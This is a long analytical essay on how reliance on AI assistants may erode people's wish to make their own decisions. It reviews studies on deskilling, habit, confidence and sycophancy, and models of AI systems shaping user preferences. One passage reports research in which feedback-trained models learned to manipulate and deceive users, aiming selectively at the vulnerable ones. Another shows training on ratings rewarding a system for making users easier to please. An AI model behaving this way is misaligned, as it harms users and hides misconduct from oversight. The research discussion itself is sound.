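The people who relied on Claude most heavily often did not seem content to delegate. Some asked whether to shower or eat first, said they couldn't make decisions, and became distressed at the thought of losing access. Contented delegation would be harder to find by studying conversations, since a person whose agent quietly pays her bills has little reason to start one about it.

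### Following the same people over time

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. Changes in what people talked about can't fully explain the rise, because it also occurred within the riskiest topics. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the sample. Users may also have become more comfortable asking for personal advice.

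This trend doesn't show whether any particular person changed, because the study did not track users from one conversation to the next. The trading game study did track individuals, but only for about an hour. Over the three rounds of each game, players came to rely on the AI less when deciding whether to accept an offer, while their reliance on it when making offers stayed about the same.

Other studies have followed chatbot users for longer. Wheeler and colleagues mention longitudinal work that links chatbot use to changes in loneliness and emotional dependence, and Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained use that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being. These outcomes are different from the wish for control, because a person can become dependent on an assistant and hate it, or stop feeling lonely and still insist on choosing her own doctor.

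None of these studies shows that anyone's wish for control declined. The strongest evidence of change over time is about what people ask AI to do. People could ask AI to do more, or trust it more, and still value making their own decisions as much as before.

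## How the wish to decide can fade with use

A person may keep delegating because she no longer cares about deciding for herself. Or she may care as much as ever but find that deciding has become too hard, because she is out of practice or finds it more tiring than she used to. Only the first is a decline in demand for agency. Economists would call it a change in taste and the second a change in cost.

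### A change in cost and a change in taste

An invented example with made-up numbers separates them. Suppose that deciding for herself is worth this much to a person:

skill + enjoyment of control − effort

In this example, the value to a person of deciding for herself is skill plus enjoyment minus effort. Skill is how good the results are when she decides, enjoyment is what she gets out of being the one who decides, and effort is the time and trouble it takes. At first these are 8, 3 and 2, so deciding for herself is worth 9. She turns down an AI system that would do the job for her because it is worth 8.5. Then the AI improves to 10, and she hands the job over.

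Without practice, her skill falls by 10 percent a year, to 7.2 after one year and 6.48 after two. The AI then gets worse, perhaps because the company cuts costs, and its value drops back to 8.5, the level at which she used to turn it down. But deciding for herself is now worth 6.48 + 3 − 2 = 7.48, so she keeps delegating, although she enjoys control as much as before.

A second person starts from the same numbers and hands over the job at the same time. Her skill stays at 8, but her enjoyment of control falls from 3 to 1. Deciding for herself is now worth 7, and she also keeps delegating.

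| | Skill | Enjoyment | Effort | Deciding for herself | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Both, when the AI improves | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| First person, two years later | 6.48 | 3 | 2 | 7.48 | 8.5 |
| Second person, two years later | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8.5 |
| First person, after retraining | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Second person, after retraining | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8.5 |

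Retraining brings back the first person and does nothing for the second, who had no skill to recover.

The example also shows what happens to each woman's demand for agency. Leaving enjoyment aside, the first woman's own decisions were worth 6 at the start, so refusing an AI worth 8.5 meant giving up 2.5, and she was willing to give up as much as 3. Two years later she would have to give up 4.02 to refuse it, but the most she is willing to give up is still 3. The second woman would still have to give up only 2.5, but she is now willing to give up at most 1.

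The first person would take the job back from an AI worth 8.5 as long as her skill was above 7.5, but it drops below that after about seven months. A temporary improvement in AI can therefore lead to permanent delegation if it lasts long enough.

She might have accepted this knowingly. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction (1988) describes people who know that consuming something now will make them want more of it later, and take that into account. In the example, delegating makes her better off by 1 a year for two years and then worse off by 0.5 a year, so she gains overall unless she lives with the weaker AI for more than four years. Critics of the theory, including the philosopher Jon Elster, reply that real addicts are often ambivalent and wish they had more self-control.

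The model oversimplifies by treating skill and enjoyment as separate, when people tend to enjoy what they do well. If the first person came to enjoy deciding less as her skill declined, the greater effort it took would have changed her taste for it, and retraining might partly reverse both changes.

### Habit

A habit starts with repeating something in the same setting. Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers to do something simple every day, such as drinking a glass of water with lunch, and to report how automatic it felt. Among those whose reports followed a clear curve, the typical person took 66 days for the behavior to become nearly as automatic as it would get, though times ranged from 18 to 254 days.

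A habit persists because the person doesn't stop to compare the options again. In a 2011 experiment, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn. So a habit can outlast the liking that started it, and a change of setting can interrupt it.

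Interruptions don't bring everyone back, though. In 2014 a strike closed part of the London Underground for two days and forced many commuters to find another route. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems (2017) found that about 5 percent of those affected stuck with the new route afterward, apparently because they had been taking a worse one out of habit. Most of the others went back to their old routes. If an outage forced contented delegators to manage their own affairs for a week, a few might likewise keep doing so while most went back to delegating.

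This evidence about habits is good, but it concerns things people do themselves. A standing arrangement with an AI agent takes even less to maintain. The agent pays the bills every month until someone tells it to stop, so Ben could have continued the arrangement by doing nothing.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Skill loss begins when a person stops practicing, and it can compound, because each decline in skill makes it more attractive to hand over the next decision. The obvious way to reverse it is to practice again. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software wasn't AI, but their situation is close to that of someone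 who has delegated to AI for years.

The best-known study of AI and skill loss is about colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and the drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

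The doctors may not have lost any skill, however. A doctor who can still recognize an adenoma as well as ever will miss some if she looks less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI, but did not measure these. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends drawing the camera back out while looking for growths. That would have been a useful sign of effort.

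The AI may also have done no harm. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a smaller share than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues would say the AI made up for only part of the doctors' decline, but a change in patients or workload could also explain the result.

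A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
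|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the less experienced doctors had only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and that group was still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish decline might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If performance recovers soon after people stop using AI, the decline seems more likely to come from reduced effort than from lost skill, though renewed practice without AI could also explain the recovery. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it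 an early signal.

Other trials study people who are still learning, so they test whether AI keeps people from gaining a skill rather than whether it makes them lose one. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to practice math with or without AI help. One version of the AI worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was a tutor with instructions designed to protect learning. During practice, grades were 48 percent higher with the ordinary version and 127 percent higher with the tutor than without AI. When AI was then taken away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. The tutor version largely avoided this drop.

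Scientific American also describes a smaller trial at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent.

Both trials measure skill, so they provide little evidence about whether the students or engineers wanted to work without AI, and they don't show that adults forget what they already know. Taking AI away doesn't always make people work less well, either. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around the time Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without it, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks.

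### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure motivation as well as skill. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. People worked on fraction problems in the first two experiments and answered reading questions in the third. Some had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering wrong.

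| On the last three problems | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment was flawed because the researchers dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. The second experiment tested participants before anyone had AI, and the gaps between those given AI and those not given it shrank. The gap in problems solved was still statistically significant, but chance could easily explain the gap in problems skipped.

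In the second experiment, 61 percent of participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. People who had asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who ask for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on the early test.

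Liu and colleagues treat the solve rate as a measure of performance and the skip rate as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. I think the second claim goes too far, because people who expect to fail have less reason to spend time on a problem, even when a wrong answer carries no penalty. Skipping also differs from delegating, since nobody else solved the skipped problem. The skip rate probably reflects people's willingness to make an effort more than how much they valued deciding for themselves.

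That fits one of the explanations Liu and colleagues offer. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, doing the same work alone feels slower and harder, so they ask for help again, and the contrast grows. In the invented example, this would raise effort above 2 and leave enjoyment at 3. Nobody yet knows whether this cycle happens over months. The participants used AI for only about ten minutes, and the researchers tested them right afterward, when some may simply have been annoyed at losing it.

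Wu and colleagues (2025) measured motivation more directly by asking people about it. According to *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which reuses their data, people performed better with AI but reported less intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) when they then did another task without it.

Surveys of students often suggest the opposite. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65 percent of respondents said AI had increased their motivation to learn, and 13 percent said it had reduced it. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments that also found gains. These results may be compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding, because people can feel more motivated while they have help and less motivated once it is gone. But none of these studies measured whether people wanted to run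 their own affairs.

### Lower confidence

People may also stop deciding because they think they have become bad at it, whether or not they have. If the first person in the example still had a skill of 8 but believed it was 6.48, she would keep delegating just as if her skill had fallen. She would need to try the job and see that she could still do it, rather than retrain.

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied 302 people as they wrote a short argumentative essay with an AI model. After each exchange, participants rated their confidence that they could complete the essay on their own and their trust in the model to help. Confidence tended to fall as they went on, and trust tended to rise. Those who lost confidence were more likely to ask the model to edit their text, while those who lost it and then recovered it were more likely to ask for feedback. No one wrote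 without the model, so some of the decline may have come from tiredness or from finding the essay harder than expected. It is also unclear whether losing confidence led people to ask for edits or seeing the edits lowered their confidence.

Longer use also leads some people to doubt themselves. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 270 students described losing initiative and relying more on AI, and many had come to doubt their academic ability. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), researchers interviewed programming students, five of whom seemed confident only while they had AI. One said that without it, "I would probably fail the class." Another student used AI sparingly, expecting heavy use to erode confidence. Interviews like these show that AI use can lead to self-doubt, but not how often it does.

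Some people become too confident instead. Wharton's online journal, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the students in Bastani and colleagues' trial were overly optimistic about how much they had learned with AI, and didn't notice that they had learned less. People like them might take decisions back for the wrong reason, or never notice that they no longer could. The kind of help may also affect confidence. In a very small study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), all five people who got AI help with individual sentences became less confident, while confidence rose on average among those who got help with ideas.

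Low confidence persists because someone who never acts alone never finds out that she can. Liu and colleagues give this as their second explanation for why people gave up. It resembles learned helplessness, which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier described in 1967. They gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. Most of these dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided by jumping over a barrier, while dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks usually escaped. In follow-up work, researchers dragged helpless dogs over the barrier until they went on their own.

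The comparison with delegators is loose, because the dogs suffered and could do nothing about it, whereas contented delegators get good results and are free to act. A closer comparison is a 1972 experiment in which pigeons that had received free grain whatever they did were slower to learn to peck a key for food. The researchers wondered whether the birds had learned to be lazy, but others soon disputed that interpretation. Maier and Seligman revised their own theory in 2016. They now think that passivity is an animal's default reaction to prolonged distress, not a learned one, and that animals learn they have control if they get the chance. If something similar is true of people, Ana's years of managing her own affairs may protect her in a way that Dev's upbringing does not.

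### Making peace with a choice

When people act against their values, they may change those values to reduce the discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. A man who likes to think of himself as independent, and then notices that software plans his weekends, can take back the planning or decide that he never cared about it, which is less work. Ben's claim that he never liked deciding may have started this way.

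The man keeps his new attitude because giving it up would bring the discomfort back. Retraining would not change it, since he can already plan a weekend. He might change his mind if he could take the planning back without admitting a mistake, for example because his circumstances had changed.

The evidence for this pathway is mixed. In a classic 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, let them choose one of two, and had them rate the products again. They now liked the one they had chosen more and the other one less. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that imprecise first ratings would produce this pattern even if nobody's tastes changed, but Keise Izuma and colleagues, among others, have found such changes with designs that deal with this problem. However, in a 2024 study by David Vaidis and colleagues, 39 laboratories repeated another classic dissonance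 experiment, in which people write an essay against their own views, and those who were free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than those who weren't. None of this research tested whether people talk themselves out of wanting control over their lives.

### What other people do

Social norms can change both how much effort it takes to handle one's own affairs and how much one wants to. If most tenants use AI agents, a landlord may stop answering the phone, and a tenant who wants to deal with him herself will need more time. Keeping the phone line open would reverse that. Or she may begin to feel that booking her own train is odd, like washing clothes by hand, and stop enjoying it. Reversing that would require other people to change too, which is hard for any one person to bring about. Each new generation may also start from a different idea of what is normal.

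Norms affect ordinary behavior, though often not by much. Hunt Allcott (2011) studied about 600,000 American households, some of which received letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbors'. The letters reduced use by an average of 2 percent. There is much less evidence about AI and norms. The students in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* said that knowing AI could do their assignments affected their motivation, even when they didn't use it. That effect comes from AI being available rather than from other students using it, but the two causes will be hard to separate once nearly everyone has an agent.

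### Finding out that one prefers it

The last pathway is the least worrying. Someone may try delegation, compare it with deciding for herself, and discover that she never got much from control. In the invented example, the second person's enjoyment would have been 1 all along, and the 3 was a mistake. Elster distinguishes this kind of learning from adaptation to one's options. A good trial starts the change, and further good experience keeps it going. The change should reverse only if she learns something new, such as that the agent has been making poor choices.

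People seem to misjudge what control is worth to them. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) let photography students keep one of two prints they had made, and gave some of them several days to change their minds. Those students liked their prints less than the students whose choice was final, yet most students who were asked beforehand preferred to have the option. The participants in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment also overrated their own choices, so some of them would have been right to delegate more as they learned how well they were doing.

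Asking people whether they miss deciding is a poor way to tell learning from dissonance, because both lead them to say no. A better test would have them run their own affairs again and then offer to let the AI take over. The trial would need to last long enough for their skills to return. If Ben took back his bills for a week, he would probably hate it, but that might be only because he is out of practice. Unless Ana sometimes does the work herself, her yearly review compares the system with an increasingly old memory of doing it.

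## When the AI system helps to form the wish to delegate

The changes described so far could happen even if the AI system stayed the same. But companies keep adjusting their systems, partly in response to what users say and do. If a system changes what its users want, and the company then relies on their approval to improve it, the system has helped to set the standard by which people judge it.

Suppose an assistant starts making small decisions without asking its user. She gets used to this and begins to find its questions annoying. She gives better ratings when the assistant doesn't ask, and the company concludes that she wants fewer questions. The next version asks even fewer, and she gets used to that too.

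Companies usually pool feedback from many people, so Carla's ratings may change the system that Ana uses. Pooling can also make it look as if people's wants have changed when they haven't, because the average rating goes up if those who dislike the new version leave.

### How changing the user can raise the score

Suppose Carla's AI system can either let her choose among the options for her savings and bills or decide everything and tell her afterward. Her money does equally well either way. At first she gives 6 out of 10 to months when she chooses and 4 to months when the system decides, because she likes having a say. After the system has decided for three months, she has lost track of her finances and finds them a nuisance. She now gives 9 to months when the system decides and would give 3 to a month of choosing.

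| Over one year | Months 1–3 | Months 4–12 | Total rating | Total by her original wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla chooses | 3 × 6 | 9 × 6 | 72 | 72 |
| The system decides | 3 × 4 | 9 × 9 | 93 | 48 |

If the company trains the system to get the highest total rating over a year, it will end up with one that decides everything for Carla. The system must be raising its ratings by making her easier to please, because judged by what she originally wanted, she would have been better off choosing for herself. Nobody at the company has to intend this. The company could get the same result without training for the long term, by testing two versions for a year and keeping the one with the higher ratings.

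The two totals are equal, at 30, after five months, and any shorter trial would favor letting her choose.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The reward function, which specifies how good each action is in each state, normally never changes. They let it depend on a person's "cognitive state," meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. The system's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the outside world.

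Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man named Bob, who would hate to see conspiracy theories and rates the experience at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at +100. If a system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third. The system should never show him this material according to his original preferences, but always should according to his later ones. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person might have.

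They also proved a more general result for a simple setting in which a person can move from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change, a system that maximizes total ratings over a long enough period will cause the change. Carla's figures fit this result, because 9 a month eventually makes up for any early loss. Training a system to maximize ratings over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later, so a system trained only on the short term would keep producing it.

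Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which preferences a system should serve. Here is what each implies for Carla's year.

| Preferences that count | Result for Carla | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The system decides, 93 to 72 | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Those she has at the end | The system decides, 108 to 72 | Ignores what she wanted before |
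| Those she had at the start | Carla chooses, 72 to 48 | Can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | Carla chooses, if she would have stayed the same | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system leaves their development alone | Carla chooses, on the same assumption | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
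| Those she has now, looking only one month ahead | Carla chooses, 6 to 4 | Misses long-term costs |
| One set that the designers pick | Depends on the set | Someone has to justify the choice |
| All of them, so that no set ranks the system below having none | Depends on how she rates having no system | Often allows only doing nothing |

They conclude that every answer either permits influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious. They compare recommender systems, which maximize clicks and similar signals, to the first row. They compare the usual way of training chatbots to the second row, because people judge a chatbot's responses after reading them, when they may already have been swayed.

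Serving a person's original preferences can also be risky. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant helps him become one, he will hate it, so acting on his original preferences gives him new ones that conflict with the result.

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences a person's preferences whenever its actions make those preferences develop differently than they otherwise would have. By that definition, Ana's system influenced her too if trying it changed her mind. Influence in this sense may or may not be bad.

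Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on feedback produces harmful influence by training language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to use them only on those users and behave properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in a sample of conversations. Since the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can have this effect but not how often it does in commercial products.

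### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that Carroll and colleagues' most cautious answer, in the last row of the table, would mean doing nothing in most real situations. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often fine, so it needs to be governed. They also divide a person's preferences into layers that can conflict: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that make up her identity, and abstract values. Carla may want to be rid of a form tonight and still want to be someone who understands her own money.

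Their system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

- It should not set the layers of her preferences against each other.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences.
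- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second limit would do little for a contented delegator. Kanwal and Tran have the person look back from the preferences she holds at the end, and by then Carla approves. So most of the work falls to the limit on how far her preferences may move, which they write as two conditions:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

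Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences one would expect her to have at time t with the system and those expected under some baseline. The designers choose the caps δ and B. Kanwal and Tran describe the first condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance itself. A slow drift like Ben's would therefore eventually violate it, just as a sudden change would.

Choosing a baseline again raises the question of which preferences should count. Almost any contented delegator may have moved too far compared with a life without AI, but perhaps few have compared with a life with an ordinary human assistant. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context, and suggest a human tutor as the comparison for educational software. They also leave open the caps and how to measure distance. They present their proposal as a sketch, and it has no test results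 yet.

### Does flattery make people rely on AI?

The best evidence about how a system's behavior affects reliance concerns sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Sycophancy seems to be partly a by-product of training. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites research that traces it in part to people preferring agreeable answers when they compare a model's responses.

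Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In both experiments, people whose AI took their side rated its answers 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the live conversations, their willingness to return was about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

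That comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was an AI instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none, and those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Participants generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. This small effect (0.19 standard deviations) appeared early and persisted. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic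 one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found, by contrast, that participants considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. There was also weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then talked to the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic version, or nobody. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic version.

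These results can both be true, since Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with a lot of it, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared a lot with none. People may like moderate flattery but tire of more. The topic probably matters too, because someone talking about a painful friendship may want comfort more than someone allocating a portfolio does.

Cheng and colleagues worry that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it keeps people coming back. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear trend toward more sycophancy. This is somewhat reassuring about the effect of those incentives so far, but it doesn't rule out other ways of keeping users engaged.

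None of these experiments measured whether people wanted to hand over decisions. An AI that agrees with its user leaves her decision largely unchanged and may make her more confident in it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people whose AI took their side became more convinced that they had been right. Someone could therefore consult an AI about everything and become more attached to her own judgment, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to Carla. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude don't measure the wish to delegate either, since people can approve of advice and still want to decide for themselves.

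### Design, training and the user's own adaptation

Carla's company meant her to become reliant. It might have hidden the page where she could review decisions, or set the system to act unless she objected. Kanwal and Tran's model separates design choices like these from the actions a system learns through training. In the invented example about ratings, the company chose only to maximize approval, and reliance was a by-product.

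Users can also change when the system stays the same. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants felt slightly more understood by their AI over the weeks, even when it was neutral. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it had not learned more about them over time. Participants may have become better at explaining themselves or more comfortable with the AI.

Researchers could tell these causes apart by freezing a system and seeing whether people's wants still shift, or by assigning different settings at random. Intentions are harder to establish without a company's internal records, and they can change. A company may discover by accident that people give higher ratings when the system asks fewer questions. If it then keeps the number of questions low because this makes users reliant, it now intends a reliance that began as a by-product.

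Much of the evidence on default settings comes from outside AI. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Employees could opt out, but 86 percent participated, compared with 49 percent of similar employees hired before the change. People would probably also leave many tasks to an AI agent that acts unless told otherwise, whether or not they liked the arrangement.

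In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Schrage argues that no default is neutral, because every act of delegation strengthens some of a person's abilities and weakens others. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person is like several selves with competing interests. A finance chief who approves 16 of 17 recommendations at midnight may be following her tired self, who wants an empty queue, rather than the self who set the company's priorities that morning. An agent that makes approval effortless favors the tired self's interest in clearing the queue.

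As a remedy, Schrage proposes a charter that the person writes after reflection and a device he calls Reflective Escrow. When the stakes are high enough, the agent finishes the work but withholds the result until the person revises her instructions in a way that shows she has reconsidered the task. This would give her regular practice in setting aims and supervising, but less in doing the tasks herself.

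He offers no data, and "every" is too strong, since a person who has never done her own taxes loses no skill by handing them over. The charter also gives priority to the preferences its author had when she wrote it. Schrage defends this on the grounds that she wrote it at a distance from temptation and can revise it later, but it is still a choice about which preferences count. Ana, who reviews her arrangement every year, already does something similar. Carla's system could have had such a device, but her company had no reason to add it.

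### Teachers and advisers change what people want too

One objection is that AI is not alone in shaping what people want. Teachers give students interests they didn't have before, therapists help people stop wanting things that harm them, and a good financial adviser may turn a spender into a saver. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and that many people see this as part of what they are for.

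Carla's numbers also fit a case that supports the reply. Suppose a piano student rates a month of playing songs by ear at 6 and a month of studying classical pieces at 4. After three months of classical study, she rates it at 9 and playing by ear at 3. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would say her teacher did well. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. The influence can seem desirable when a different story is attached to the same numbers, so we can't tell education from manipulation by the mathematics alone.

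The reply shows that a system doesn't always wrong people when it changes what they want, but it is weaker against the worry about incentives. A piano teacher generally hopes that her students will one day play without her, whereas a company that trains its system to maximize use gains nothing when a user learns to manage alone. Human advisers can have the same conflict of interest. An adviser who charges a yearly percentage of a client's savings loses income if the client learns to invest for herself. But he has perhaps a hundred clients and changes his methods slowly, while a software company can try several versions on millions of people and keep whichever brings them back most often.

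The piano student also knows that lessons are likely to change her taste and may have signed up for that reason, whereas Carla signed up to get her bills paid.

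## Elster's sour grapes applied to delegation

Carroll and colleagues asked which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Philosophers had debated a version of this problem decades earlier, when they asked which preferences a government should count. Elster gave the best-known statement of it in *Sour Grapes* (1983), after publishing much the same argument in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982).

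Elster criticizes the kind of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so Elster argues that his opinion can't justify keeping him away. Richard Holton adds in his preface to the 2016 edition that if people's wants adapted completely to whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them, and a theory that counts only satisfied wants would give no reason to choose one policy over another.

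Elster's main historical example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Suppose that people were content before it and would have chosen to stay as they were, but that industry then raised their hopes even more than their incomes, leaving them more frustrated yet unwilling to go back. We can't tell whether this was progress just from how people rank the options, because people in each way of life prefer their own. If we judge by total satisfaction, it was a mistake. Elster finds that unacceptable, because he thinks some gains in autonomy are worth a loss of satisfaction, and he doesn't want societies to solve their problems with tranquilizers. He admits that his argument has a gap, because some of the frustration might have come from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian could reasonably ignore.

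By the same sums, leaving Ben as he is would come out better. If he took his finances back, he would probably start to want things he can't easily have, such as a better pension, and become less satisfied. If Elster is right, that drop in satisfaction would not settle whether Ben had made a mistake. But the argument applies to Ben only if his present contentment is sour grapes, and people become content with what they have in several other ways.

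### How a preference adapts, and what resembles it

Adaptive preference change begins when a person wants something she believes she can't have. Continuing to want it is unpleasant, and the tension eases as the thing comes to seem less attractive. She then takes her new view to be a judgment about the thing itself, as the fox does with the grapes. Elster attributes the change to a drive, such as the drive to reduce cognitive dissonance, rather than to a decision. He adds that the change tends to overshoot, leaving people with lower aspirations than their situation requires.

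Elster's essay compares this with other processes that have similar causes or results, though it mentions addiction only in passing.

| Process | How it differs from sour grapes | What it might look like in a delegator |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | She finds out more about the options | Trying an AI system and discovering that she doesn't miss the paperwork |
| Character planning | She changes her wants on purpose | Deciding to stop caring who books her trains, and working at it |
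| Precommitment | The want comes first, and she limits her options because of it | Giving the system sole control of her savings so that she can't spend them |
| Manipulation | Someone else deliberately shapes what she wants | Relying on a system whose makers designed it to discourage her from choosing |
| Wishful thinking | Her beliefs about the situation change, rather than what she values | Assuming without checking that the system never makes mistakes |
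| Addiction | Using the thing creates the craving, whatever else is available | Becoming distressed whenever the system is offline |
| Counteradaptive preference | She wants something because she can't have it | Longing to do her own taxes only after losing the chance |

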